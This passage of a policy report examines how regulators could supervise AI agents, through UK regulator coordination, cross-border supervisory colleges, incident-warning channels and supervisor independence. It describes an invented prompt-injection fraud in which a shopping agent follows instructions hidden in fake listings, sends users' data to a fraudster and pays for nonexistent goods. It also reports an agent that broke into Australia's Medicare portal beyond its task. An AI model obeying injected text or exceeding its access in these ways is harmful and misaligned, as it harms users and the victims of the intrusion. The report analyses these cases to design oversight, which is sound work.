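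Full conversion would make the institute the supervisor. OpenAI, which would be one of the supervised companies, wants the government to build on CAISI's expertise and increase its funding. Thomas would move CAISI's pre-release testing and its coordination of other agencies into a new supervisor within Commerce. Standards, international work and assessments of foreign adversaries' models would stay at NIST, so companies could still discuss technical standards with staff who could not punish them.

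The new supervisor would approve the industry body's rules, decide which developers had to join it, hear appeals, and regulate open-weight models, which anyone can download. It would start small, because CAISI's annual budget would pay for only ten engineers at Thomas's suggested $1 million a year each.

Thomas's split would also leave testing and enforcement in the same agency. If Congress adopts it, some experienced testers should stay at NIST, with their own right of access to models, so that someone outside the supervisor can find out why one of its tests missed a fault.

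## Working with sector regulators

Suppose 400,000 people use the same AI agent to shop online. A fraudster posts fake listings for cheap heaters and hides instructions in the text. The agent can't reliably tell those instructions from its user's own, a known weakness called prompt injection. It searches users' inboxes for personal details, sends them to the fraudster and pays for heaters that don't exist. Over one weekend, 8,000 users lose £45 each, or £360,000 in total.

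Four UK regulators would each have a reason to investigate part of this invented case.

| Part of the case | Regulator | What it could investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of personal data | Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | Whether the agent's provider limited and secured its access to inboxes |
| Unauthorised payments | Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Whether the provider needed authorisation, and how banks handled the payments |
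| Misleading listings | Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Whether the seller, the marketplace or the provider misled consumers |
| Fraudulent content in search results | Ofcom, the communications regulator | Whether the agent counts as a search service and, if so, whether its provider reduced the risk of fraud |

The four regulators belong to a voluntary group, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). *The Future of Agentic AI* (DRCF, 2026) divides a similar case, a retailer's customer assistant, among them in much the same way. The forum also points out that an agent can collect data, compare products, accept terms and pay almost simultaneously. The law treats these as separate acts, so each regulator would see only part of the event.

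Each bank would also see only some of the disputed payments. If the victims were spread evenly over 20 banks, each bank would have 400 disputed payments totalling £18,000, which could pass for ordinary fraud. UK banks must normally refund payments that a customer did not authorise, but a bank could argue that these customers authorised the payments when they let the agent pay. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the FCA has asked firms to consider whether they should accept payments instructed by an agent, and what liabilities that would create.

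None of the four regulators is responsible for the weakness itself. If it lies in the underlying model, agents that book travel or switch energy suppliers may have it too, but nobody has the job of finding those agents or making the developer fix the model. Reed and colleagues give a real example of a regulator whose powers didn't cover the source of a problem. Ofcom could investigate whether the social network X had reduced the risk of users seeing illegal AI-generated images, but not how the standalone Grok service created such images.

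### A forum without powers

The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) began in July 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) moved from observer to full member in April 2021. A small central team coordinates the work, and members lend staff to particular projects. The forum cannot open an investigation, demand documents or overrule a member.

In its 2026/27 workplan, DRCF (2026) promises a Research Lab to coordinate its members' research, and a review of regulatory measures for managing AI risks to consumers. MLex's *Fast-moving AI set as priority for UK cross-agency regulatory oversight* (2026) lists smart data, economic growth and online harms among the other priorities.

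The DRCF's work on agents started with its *Call for Views* (2025), which asked firms, academics and civil society groups about regulatory problems. Some respondents wanted the regulators to clarify who is legally responsible when several sets of rules apply to one agent. Small firms in particular wanted clearer guidance on privacy law, which the DRCF says can take a lot of time to work through.

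On 30 October, the four regulators confirmed in a joint statement, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), that existing law applies to personal agents. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes a later DRCF report on consumers. In one survey it cites, 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order. The report also found that consumers may overestimate how well regulation protects them, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026) notes. A victim of the heater fraud, for example, might easily assume that one regulator was handling the whole case.

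The regulators had a real case to deal with in November, when Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in Britain. The Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) reports that Meta changed its consumer terms after talks with the CMA and agreed to voluntary monitoring of the product by the ICO. The FCA issued a statement on when agents need authorisation. The ICO's William Malcolm says in a blog post, *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (2026), that its guidance on agents is due in spring 2027, months after the launch.

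These are useful results, but the CMA and the ICO could have obtained them without the forum. The DRCF also sent a joint letter to the Chancellor and three other ministers on 16 November (DRCF, 2026). *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes the regulators' complaint that some firms had engaged early but others had not been consistently open with every relevant regulator. Because the forum is voluntary, it can only ask a firm to talk to all four regulators.

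The forum has made it easier for businesses to get advice. DRCF's *Annual Reports* record a one-year pilot of an AI and Digital Hub, where an innovator could put one question to several regulators and get a joint answer. According to DRCF's *News & Events*, the forum received £800,000 in 2025 to build a single online library of digital regulation. Neither project helps regulators deal with a firm that doesn't want to comply.

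In 2021 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee called the forum a step in the right direction but found that it lacked robust ways to settle conflicts between regulators. The committee wanted Parliament to put the forum on a statutory footing and let it direct its members, but five years later the forum is still voluntary.

Australia's Digital Platform Regulators Forum (DP-REG) also has four members. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital platform regulators forum's adopted memorandum of understanding* (2026) lists them as the competition, communications and privacy regulators and the eSafety Commissioner, who deals with online harm. They signed a memorandum in June 2026 to formalise how the forum works, but it cannot give them powers they lack in law. The forum has no financial regulator, so no member would oversee the heater payments. For 2026–28, DP-REG plans to improve its systems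 for sharing information and its "authorising environments", which presumably means the legal permissions to share it.

### Making coordination binding

Regulators often cannot share what they know. Under the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act, FCA staff commit a crime if they disclose confidential information about a firm without legal permission. A legal gateway permits disclosure to named recipients for stated purposes. The FCA would be able to share such information with a new systemic supervisor only in limited circumstances, such as when doing so helped the FCA do its own work, until the Treasury added the supervisor to the list of recipients. The gateway would also have to cover faults that break no law, because every agent in the drug-ordering loop described earlier obeyed the rules.

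A duty to consult requires a regulator to seek another regulator's views before it decides. The Online Safety Act, for example, requires Ofcom to consult the Information Commissioner on its codes of practice. Such a duty does not guarantee agreement, and it could delay an emergency order. Legislators could let a supervisor for AI agents issue emergency orders first and consult within a day.

When several authorities have power over the same case, a lead-authority rule decides which of them takes it. UK competition law has such a rule. The CMA shares its competition powers with the FCA, Ofcom and other regulators in their own sectors, and those with an interest in a case must agree who will handle it. If they can't agree within a reasonable time, the CMA decides. The EU's Digital Services Act goes further and lets the European Commission take over a national case against a very large platform.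 *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Giardini, 2026) reports that the Commission did so in March 2026 with a Dutch investigation of Snapchat.

Joint inspections save a company from answering the same questions several times. The UK's financial regulators will jointly oversee four cloud and technology providers that the Treasury designated in July 2026, according to Mondaq's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026). A joint team inspecting an agent platform could include specialists in payments, personal data and AI models. The law should let each authority use the team's findings, or each will have to collect the evidence again.

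All of these tools need deadlines. Suppose the regulators have four hours after an alert to agree on a lead regulator for the heater fraud, and the systemic supervisor names one if they fail. The lead then has six hours to act, for example by getting banks to hold the agent's payments. If the losses are spread evenly over 48 hours and the alert comes at the start, this cuts the number of victims from 8,000 to about 1,700. If the alert comes a day late, the number is about 5,700. A deadline achieves much less unless someone is comparing the banks' reports over the weekend.

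### Who would do what

The division of labour below is the author's own proposal, not a summary of any law.

| Matter | Sector regulators | Systemic supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| A firm's use of agents | Set and enforce rules on safety, privacy and fair treatment | Record which models and platforms essential functions depend on |
| A fault in a shared model or platform | Limit its use in their own industries | Find the cause, warn other industries and, in severe cases, order a remedy |
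| Harm that spreads between industries | Provide records and protect people in their own industries | Trace the spread and, if necessary, name a lead regulator |
| Fines and compensation | Decide them under existing law | No role |

Sector regulators should keep responsibility for how AI agents are used in their industries because they know what a safe dose or a suspicious payment looks like. But each sees only its own industry. The Mills Review, the FCA's 2026 study of AI in retail finance, recommended that the FCA build an AI-based supervision system to detect patterns of harm across many firms, according to Reed and colleagues. If that system found a fault in financial firms' agents, it would not show that pharmacies' agents had the same fault.

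Reed and colleagues expect similar patterns outside finance. Agents at many firms could make the same mistake about when to share personal data, or content filters could make the same errors about which posts to allow. They doubt that regulators have enough expertise to analyse such risks, and suggest requiring the major AI providers to do it. The providers know their models best, but they would be looking for faults in their own products, so the supervisor would need staff who could check their work.

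The main practical difficulty is that investigators see the harm before they know the cause. On the first morning of the heater fraud, nobody could tell whether the fault lay in the provider's settings, an agent platform or the model. The regulators should therefore decide which of them leads first by the type of harm. The FCA could lead at first because people were losing money, and the supervisor could take over the search for the cause once a second industry reported harm involving the same model.

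### Duplicated demands

The provider of the shopping agent would normally have to tell the ICO about a serious data breach within 72 hours of discovering it. The FCA, the CMA and Ofcom might then ask their own questions, and a systemic supervisor would add a fifth set. With a single form, the provider could enter the shared facts once, and each authority would ask only for what it still needed.

A form cannot resolve conflicts between the rules. Reed and colleagues note that an EU bank using AI to score borrowers must comply with data protection, AI, investment, consumer credit and equality laws, which require incompatible assessments of the same system. In Britain, the ICO wants agents to keep traceable logs but also to use no more personal data than they need. If the supervisor demanded records of every conversation, a provider might be unable to satisfy both authorities. The supervisor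 could instead ask for a log of the agent's actions and permissions, without the contents of any messages.

Better sharing could also discourage firms from looking for problems. If monitoring that the FCA requires reveals bias, the same evidence may show that the firm has broken data protection law. Reed and colleagues warn that firms will prefer not to know about problems when knowing only adds to their liability. The limit suggested earlier on using a company's report against it would help, but it would delay some fines because the ICO would first have to gather its own evidence.

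Developers also face duplication, because each regulator that extends its rules to AI suppliers may ask the same developer for something different. Under the proposed division of responsibilities, sector regulators would send technical demands about a shared model through the supervisor, which could spot contradictions. Regulators would still deal directly with a developer that sold its own agent to consumers.

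### Cases that each side leaves to the other

The heater fraud could fall into a regulatory gap. Under the specimen clause, the supervisor could not order the developer to fix the model, because payments have not stopped and the 8,000 victims are far below the example threshold of one million people.

Sector regulators could still put pressure on the developer through its customers. Reed and colleagues describe FCA outsourcing rules that require firms to ensure their suppliers cooperate with the regulator and give it access to data and premises. These rules have led suppliers to offer special contracts to financial firms. Other regulators could do the same for agents, although this would not help with a developer whose customers are all unregulated.

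An update can also move an agent from one regulator's remit into another's. The Legal 500 gives the example of an assistant that explains household spending and later starts recommending loans, which may require FCA authorisation. Providers could be required to report each significant change to one shared address, and the supervisor's staff would forward the report to every regulator affected.

Some sectors are not represented on the DRCF. The medicines regulator is not a member, so the forum would not automatically discuss the pharmacy agents in the earlier example. Loosemore knows of no senior figure in the UK government who has published a position on agents that use public services on a citizen's behalf. A faulty agent could miss thousands of benefit deadlines without deceiving a consumer or making a payment. The department that pays the benefits would need to name someone to deal with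 the supervisor, just as a regulator would.

Finally, other regulators might delay acting because they expect the new supervisor to step in. The FCA could assume that the supervisor would handle a faulty model, while the supervisor assumed that the FCA would handle the payments lost as a result. A rule would prevent this: whichever authority receives a report first keeps the case until another accepts it in writing.

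## Supervising platforms that operate across borders

The four regulators in the heater fraud answer to one parliament and can settle their differences under one country's law. If an American company runs the shopping agent, the regulators can still question its British customers, but the people who can change the agent work under another government. Bank supervisors call the authority in the country where a firm is based the home supervisor, and the authority in any other country where it operates a host supervisor. They have spent 50 years working out what duties home and host supervisors have to each other, usually after a bank has failed.

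### What three bank failures exposed

On 26 June 1974 German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank that had lost heavily on currency trades. They acted at the end of the German banking day, when it was still morning in New York. Other banks had already paid Herstatt in Deutschmarks but did not receive the dollars they were owed in return. Within months the central bank governors of the G10 countries set up the Basel Committee. Under its first agreement, the 1975 Concordat, no foreign bank office was to escape supervision. The home supervisor would be mainly responsible for a foreign branch's solvency and the host supervisor for its liquidity, and the two supervisors would exchange information.

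The Concordat did not protect payments that were half complete when a bank closed. Banks had no widespread protection until 2002, when a settlement system called CLS began releasing both sides of a currency trade together. Agents could have the same problem. At 4 pm in San Francisco in June, it is 9 am the next day in Sydney. An American order issued after office hours to stop a platform would interrupt Australian agents as their working day began, including some that had paid for goods but not yet arranged delivery.

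The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) showed that a bank could arrange to have no real home supervisor. It had a holding company in Luxembourg, main banks in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, managers in London and business in about 70 countries. Several supervisors formed a group in the late 1980s to monitor the bank, but none of them was responsible for all of it. Supervisors closed it in July 1991 after auditors reported massive fraud. The Basel Committee's minimum standards of 1992 required a capable home authority to supervise every international bank as a whole. If a host country's supervisor doubted that a bank had such oversight, it could restrict the bank or keep it out.

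Iceland's banks had a home supervisor, but Iceland was too small to rescue them. Landsbanki used a branch to collect about £4.5 billion from more than 300,000 British savers. Under European rules, Iceland supervised the branch's solvency and insured its deposits. When the bank failed in October 2008, Iceland's insurance fund could not pay, so the British government compensated the savers. It also froze Landsbanki's assets under an anti-terrorism law, much as the US government later used export controls to suspend Fable. Kaupthing, another Icelandic bank, had a British subsidiary, which was a separate company with its own licence, so British authorities were able to move about £2.5 billion of its online deposits to ING Direct the same week.

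Some host countries have since insisted that foreign banks use local subsidiaries. In 2014 the Federal Reserve required foreign banks with at least $50 billion in US assets, not counting branches, to hold their American subsidiaries through one US company with its own capital.

### How a supervisory college works

A supervisory college is a standing group of the home and host supervisors of one cross-border bank. The home supervisor convenes and chairs it, and decides how much each host participates. Members share their assessments of the bank's risks, plan inspections together and agree on what to tell the bank. Under the Basel Committee's principles, a college makes no binding decisions, so each member keeps its legal powers.

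EU colleges go further by giving members four months to reach a joint decision on how much capital the group and its subsidiaries need. If they disagree, one of them can refer the dispute to the European Banking Authority, which can make a binding decision. Without a referral, the home supervisor decides for the group and each host supervisor decides for the subsidiaries it supervises.

A separate crisis management group prepares for the bank's failure. It includes central banks, finance ministries and the authorities that would handle the failure, because they would have to find money and sell businesses at short notice. Ordinary supervisors may also be slow to admit that a bank they have watched for years is failing.

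The Basel Committee's progress reports of 2015 and 2017 found that cooperation had improved, but that legal limits on sharing confidential information, scarce staff and differing expectations still hindered supervisory colleges. The European Banking Authority's reviews in the 2010s found that risk assessments had improved, but that some joint decisions did not clearly explain how the risks led to the capital figure. Both bodies were reviewing their own members' work, so these findings are unlikely to be too harsh.

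Small host countries have the most reason to worry about being left out of a supervisory college. Suppose a US agent platform has 1,000 hospital customers, made up of 960 of America's roughly 6,000 hospitals and 40 of the 50 in a small country. The small country provides only 4% of the platform's hospital customers, so the home supervisor could easily leave it out. But an outage would hit 80% of that country's hospitals and only 16% of America's. Membership should therefore depend on how much of a country's essential functions run on the platform.

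### A US agent platform with customers abroad

The Concordat assumed that a foreign bank would have an office in the host country. An agent platform can serve a country without opening an office there, which weakens almost every power that a host country can use over a foreign bank.

| Matter | What a bank's host can do | What a host can do about a US agent platform |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Refuse permission to open | Usually restrict only particular uses, such as payments |
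| Data | Require regular reports from the local office | In the EU, request documents from model developers; elsewhere, mostly rely on cooperation |
| Inspection | Enter the local office | Enter any local office, but the engineers and logs may be abroad |
| Notification | Expect a warning from the home supervisor | Rely on the company or on local reporting law |
| Stop order | Freeze local assets or close the office | Tell local customers to disconnect |

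DORA, the EU law on financial firms' technology suppliers, partly fills these gaps. Once the authorities designate a foreign supplier as critical, financial firms may keep using it only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months. The overseers can also inspect premises outside the EU, but only if the supplier consents and the other country's authority does not object. Under the AI Act, foreign developers of general-purpose models normally need an authorised representative in the EU. South Korea requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a domestic representative.

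A local subsidiary makes it easier for a supervisor to deliver an order and collect a fine, but the subsidiary may have no staff who can repair the model. Requiring it to hold local capital helps even less, because money cannot keep a hospital's agents running.

Host countries should look for controls that work when the home country does not cooperate. The most useful is control over the credentials that agents use to reach local banks, hospitals and government services. A host country could require those organisations to keep an up-to-date list of the credentials and be able to revoke them within minutes. It could also require a local copy of the agents' action logs and a fallback that customers have tested.

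Local servers would offer less protection than they appear to. The Australian government wants AI companies to train models in Australia because it believes this would give it more "access and influence", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Inspectors could visit a local data centre in person. But the order against Fable covered foreign nationals wherever they lived, so moving the model to a server in Sydney would not have kept it available to Australians. Because such an order can cut off users abroad, hosts need some say over the home authority's decisions. A college agreement could require the home authority to warn hosts before it suspends a platform, or within an hour afterwards in an emergency.

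A platform may also lack a capable home supervisor, as BCCI did. The United States has no body that supervises agent platforms as a whole, so a host country that applied the 1992 standards strictly could keep every American platform out. Few governments would accept losing them. A more realistic response is to let a platform in but limit how many essential functions can depend on it until its home country supervises it properly.

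### The Medicare breach in Australia

In June 2026 OpenAI gave an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, a research task about medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* dates the breach to 18 June, while Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* places it in the early hours of 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California.

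OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old training runs after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had recorded it by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later.

| Period | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June to 12 August | 55 | Apparently nobody |
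| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | OpenAI and, from 11 September, Services Australia, but not the prime minister's office or the AI Safety Institute |

A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have cut 26 days from the delay, but it would not have shortened the first 55 days. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. The rule also would not have prevented Australia's own delay. Services Australia took the portal offline on 15 September, but its officials did not involve the AI Safety Institute until a minister's office asked about it four days later.

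Australia had no home supervisor to call. Information Age's timeline records no warning from a US authority up to 19 September. Australia's signals intelligence agency contacted OpenAI's local team on 16 September, but the call it helped arrange with the company's security staff in San Francisco was not due until 22 September. Ministers' staff worried that OpenAI would publish first, and a Services Australia official planned to ask the company not to disclose anything without mutual agreement. A supervisory college would have settled in advance whom to call and who could speak publicly.

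Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach on 24 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Kwon apologised at the hearing on 6 October in place of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had declined to appear. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, but would now report sooner with partial information. It seems to have done so, as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that OpenAI told the New South Wales government about a later incident within 48 hours.

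OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had read patient records, and Australian ministers called the impact minor. The number of other incidents is a better argument for a college than the direct harm in this case. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. If it had also sent the full list to a college, each host could have picked out its own cases and members could have looked for a common cause.

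*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that companies still choose how, when and what to report after such breakouts. The American practices described earlier are for companies that train or test agents, so they are of limited use to foreign victims. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* points out that none of the affected organisations was training or testing agents at the time. The article, written by an executive at a security vendor, estimates that about half of the roughly 30 incidents disclosed by four developers reached an outside party.

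On 10 November Albanese's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but did not publish the review. It promised an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties, with legislation to follow in 2027. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to disclose incidents immediately. But the recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), was only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits. The government is also exploring a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. Australian police have not opened an investigation into the June breach, because nobody has formally reported a crime.

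These laws would strengthen Australia's position as a host, but courts in one country generally refuse to collect another country's fines. The penalties would therefore work best against companies with money or customers in Australia. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten similar gaps in Britain, including the lack of access to models, mandatory incident reporting and the power to stop a system.

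### The US-China incident channel

China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to warn each other about AI incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) describes a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the channel would carry rapid warnings of serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was operating or said which incidents it would cover.

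The threshold for issuing a warning will largely determine how useful the channel is. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would have met Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. Triolo's threshold would produce more warnings, including early ones, but also more warnings that the other side might ignore.

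Triolo adds that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. The US government cannot warn China about a breach that only the developer knows about. If the breach had affected a Chinese system instead of Medicare, no warning would have gone through the channel until at least August.

The November meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi did little to settle these details. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. Trump also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". In the same week, his administration moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

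### Other international venues

| Venue | What it offers | Main weakness for systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Network of AI institutes | Common methods for testing models | No powers, and China is not a member |
| G7 | A voluntary code of conduct from 2023, with company reports that the OECD collects | Excludes Australia, China, India and South Korea |
| United Nations | A scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue open to every country | No inspections or orders, and the US rejects global control of AI |
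| US-China channel | Direct warnings between the two leading AI powers | Unclear triggers, and no place for other hosts |

Australia could bring its case to the UN or the institutes' network, but neither could make OpenAI answer faster. Common reporting standards are more achievable. Australia was already working on a global approach to them when its Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) launched the rapid review, according to PM&C's *Terms of Reference*. If every country used the same definitions and identifiers, a host could match a foreign report to a failure at home.

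### Proposals for an AI stability board

In a 2023 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a "Geotechnology Stability Board", modelled partly on the FSB. The board, supported by national regulators and international standard-setters, would look for AI risks that could destabilise the world and would coordinate the response. They also proposed a separate scientific body to assess AI's effects, and talks to prevent an arms race between the United States and China.

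Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a tougher design the same year. An international organisation would certify countries instead of companies, by checking whether each country's AI rules met agreed standards and whether it enforced them. International bodies already audit how governments supervise airlines. Members could refuse imports that relied on AI from a country without a certificate. This sanction would be hard to use against the United States, because most potential members buy its models.

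Unlike the FSB, an AI board formed today would have few members with the power to act on its findings. Governments could start with a college for one widely used American platform, led by the Commerce Department and including the host countries that depend on it most. They could add more colleges later and create a board once several had found problems they could not solve alone. The sequence proposed here would not cover Chinese platforms at first, and it depends on the US government giving some body the powers of a home supervisor.

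A common objection is that rival countries will not share information. A country that explains how its agent escaped may reveal what its best model can do, and a warning about an unfixed flaw can help an attacker. Triolo accepts that the US-China channel will last only if it protects sensitive information. The Basel Committee found that even bank supervisors from friendly countries struggle to share confidential data.

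The objection is strong against a board that would collect model weights, test results or lists of flaws, but weaker against short warnings. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, countries on both sides of the Cold War signed a convention on notifying each other of nuclear accidents. It requires countries to report the time, place and nature of an accident whose radiation could seriously affect another country, but does not require nuclear-armed states to report accidents with their weapons. An AI warning could similarly give the time, the affected system, the agents' internet addresses and a contact, without identifying the model or explaining how it works.

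The recipient can often check such a warning without trusting the sender. Services Australia tested its own portal after OpenAI's email and confirmed the weakness within five days. It is much harder to detect that a rival has withheld a warning, although victims in other countries may eventually find the same agent in their own logs.

A channel between countries also fails if nobody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Warnings about AI agents should therefore go to technical staff who are on duty at all hours and have standing permission to disconnect a system before ministers decide how to respond.

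## Independence, accountability and funding

The power to disconnect a system is of little use if the official who holds it is afraid to use it. Suppose a supervisor finds a fault that has a one-in-ten chance of stopping payments across a country, which would cost $2 billion. Pausing the faulty tool would cost $50 million, so the pause is worth ordering because it avoids an expected loss of $200 million. But nine times out of ten nothing would have gone wrong without the pause, and the tenth time nobody sees the outage it prevented, while the platform's customers can always show what the pause cost them.

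Economists use the term "inaction bias" for the resulting tendency to act late or not at all. The International Monetary Fund treated it as a central problem in a 2013 paper, *Key Aspects of Macroprudential Policy*.

### Evidence that supervisors act late

Voters give politicians little reason to prevent disasters. In a 2009 study of US elections, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in later damage. Craig Brown and Serdar Dinç found a similar pattern in 21 emerging economies in the 1990s, where governments were much less likely to take over or close a failing bank just before an election than just after one.

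Supervisors also delay acting on problems they already know about. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. In the 1980s, US regulators let hundreds of insolvent savings institutions stay open, hoping they would recover, and the clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

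Congress responded in 1991 by limiting regulators' discretion. Once a bank's capital falls below set levels, its regulator must take specified steps. At the lowest level, the regulator has 90 days to close the bank or document why another course would be better. The Government Accountability Office found in 2011 that these rules had not prevented heavy losses in the financial crisis, partly because a bank's capital often falls only after its other problems are well advanced.

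A supervisor of AI agents would need a legal trigger that takes effect earlier. For example, the law could require a tested backup within 90 days once a single model runs half of a country's card payments, unless the supervisor publishes its reasons for waiting. Such rules suit cheap precautions better than shutdowns, because officials can also act too quickly when a danger is new and public. The US government suspended Fable 5 three days after its release.

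### Five safeguards for independence

A government that dislikes a supervisor's decisions can dismiss its head, cut its budget, drive out its staff or stop it from publishing. Legislators have five common safeguards against this.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | A new government replacing the head at once | A head who wants a second term may try to please the government |
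| Removal only for cause | Dismissal over an unpopular decision | Now unconstitutional for most US regulators |
| Own income | Legislators cutting the budget in revenge | The head can decline to spend the money |
| Own staff rules | Hiring freezes and low pay driving out experts | Higher pay attracts political criticism |
| Right to publish | Officials suppressing a warning | Some findings must stay secret until developers fix the flaw |

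The European Central Bank's president serves a single eight-year term, which avoids the weakness in the first row. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau shows the weakness in the third. It gets its money from the Federal Reserve without an annual vote in Congress, but in February 2025 its acting head told the Fed that the Bureau did not need its next payment. Congress cut the maximum payment by nearly half that July. The Treasury also cut the Office of Financial Research, even though that office was funded by fees.

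### What *Trump v. Slaughter* decided

For 90 years, US law allowed Congress to protect members of regulatory commissions from dismissal without cause. President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), in March 2025 because her service did not fit his administration's priorities. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had protected FTC commissioners.

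The Court reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who exercises it for him. It identified three executive powers at the FTC: writing binding rules, investigating companies and ruling on their cases in-house, and suing in federal court. A supervisor that set rules for agent platforms and penalised those that broke them would exercise executive power too.

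The ruling directly covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar commissions without cause. The dissenting justices named several of these commissions, including the energy regulator FERC and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, according to DLA Piper (2026). FERC supervises NERC, so a president can now influence grid standards by replacing FERC's members.

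The Federal Reserve is the only exception so far. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court ruled five to four that the president can remove a Fed governor only for cause, after giving notice and a chance to respond. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the majority relied on history, seeing the Fed as the successor to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which influenced the currency free from the president's full control.

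An AI supervisor has no equivalent from the 1790s. Congress could try to give it the Fed's removal protection by placing it inside the Fed, much as Saguato suggested for FSOC's work. But Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) notes that the Court has not settled how much executive power the Fed may exercise while its governors keep that protection. Power over the AI agents of hospitals and wholesalers would have nothing to do with monetary policy, so a legal challenge to it could put the Fed's independence at risk.

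Congress might also be able to protect from removal the head of a body that only collected data and published warnings, and leave the power to issue orders with an agency under the president's control. The Court said that some offices carry no executive power, and it contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". Inferring this protection from the opinion is risky, because the dissenters' list of exposed agencies includes the Chemical Safety Board, which mainly investigates accidents, and because a power to compel companies to hand over data might count as executive.

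The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also require minimum attendance for votes, or supermajorities that need support from at least one member of the minority party. It warns that such rules could make an agency slow or unable to act. They would therefore worsen inaction bias, unless Congress required a supermajority to close an investigation instead of to open one.

None of this limits other countries. The UK Parliament, for example, could still protect the head of a new supervisor from dismissal without cause.

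### Whether a private board would be safer

Thomas argues that after *Slaughter*, the board of a private industry regulator offers the best protection from changes of government. Members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board itself could remove them. In April 2026 a federal judge, Beryl Howell, accepted the main premise of his argument when she ruled that FINRA, the private regulator of securities brokers, is not part of the government. Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* quotes her conclusion that the president has "no constitutionally endowed supervisory authority over FINRA".

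But Howell upheld FINRA's powers largely because the SEC can review its decisions and rewrite its rules. Under Thomas's plan, a government agency would likewise approve the AI body's rules and budget, and could veto new board members. Suppose the board proposed a limit on how many banks could depend on one model, and the president opposed it. He could not dismiss the board, but he could replace the head of the supervising agency with someone who would reject the rule. The board could still object in public, but the banks would not have to follow the limit.

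The Constitution requires that kind of government control. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, the government cannot give a private body public power without supervising how the body uses it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the doctrine through three Supreme Court cases:

- In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers agree on wages and hours that would bind their smaller rivals.
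- In 1940 it accepted a revised law under which producers only proposed prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.
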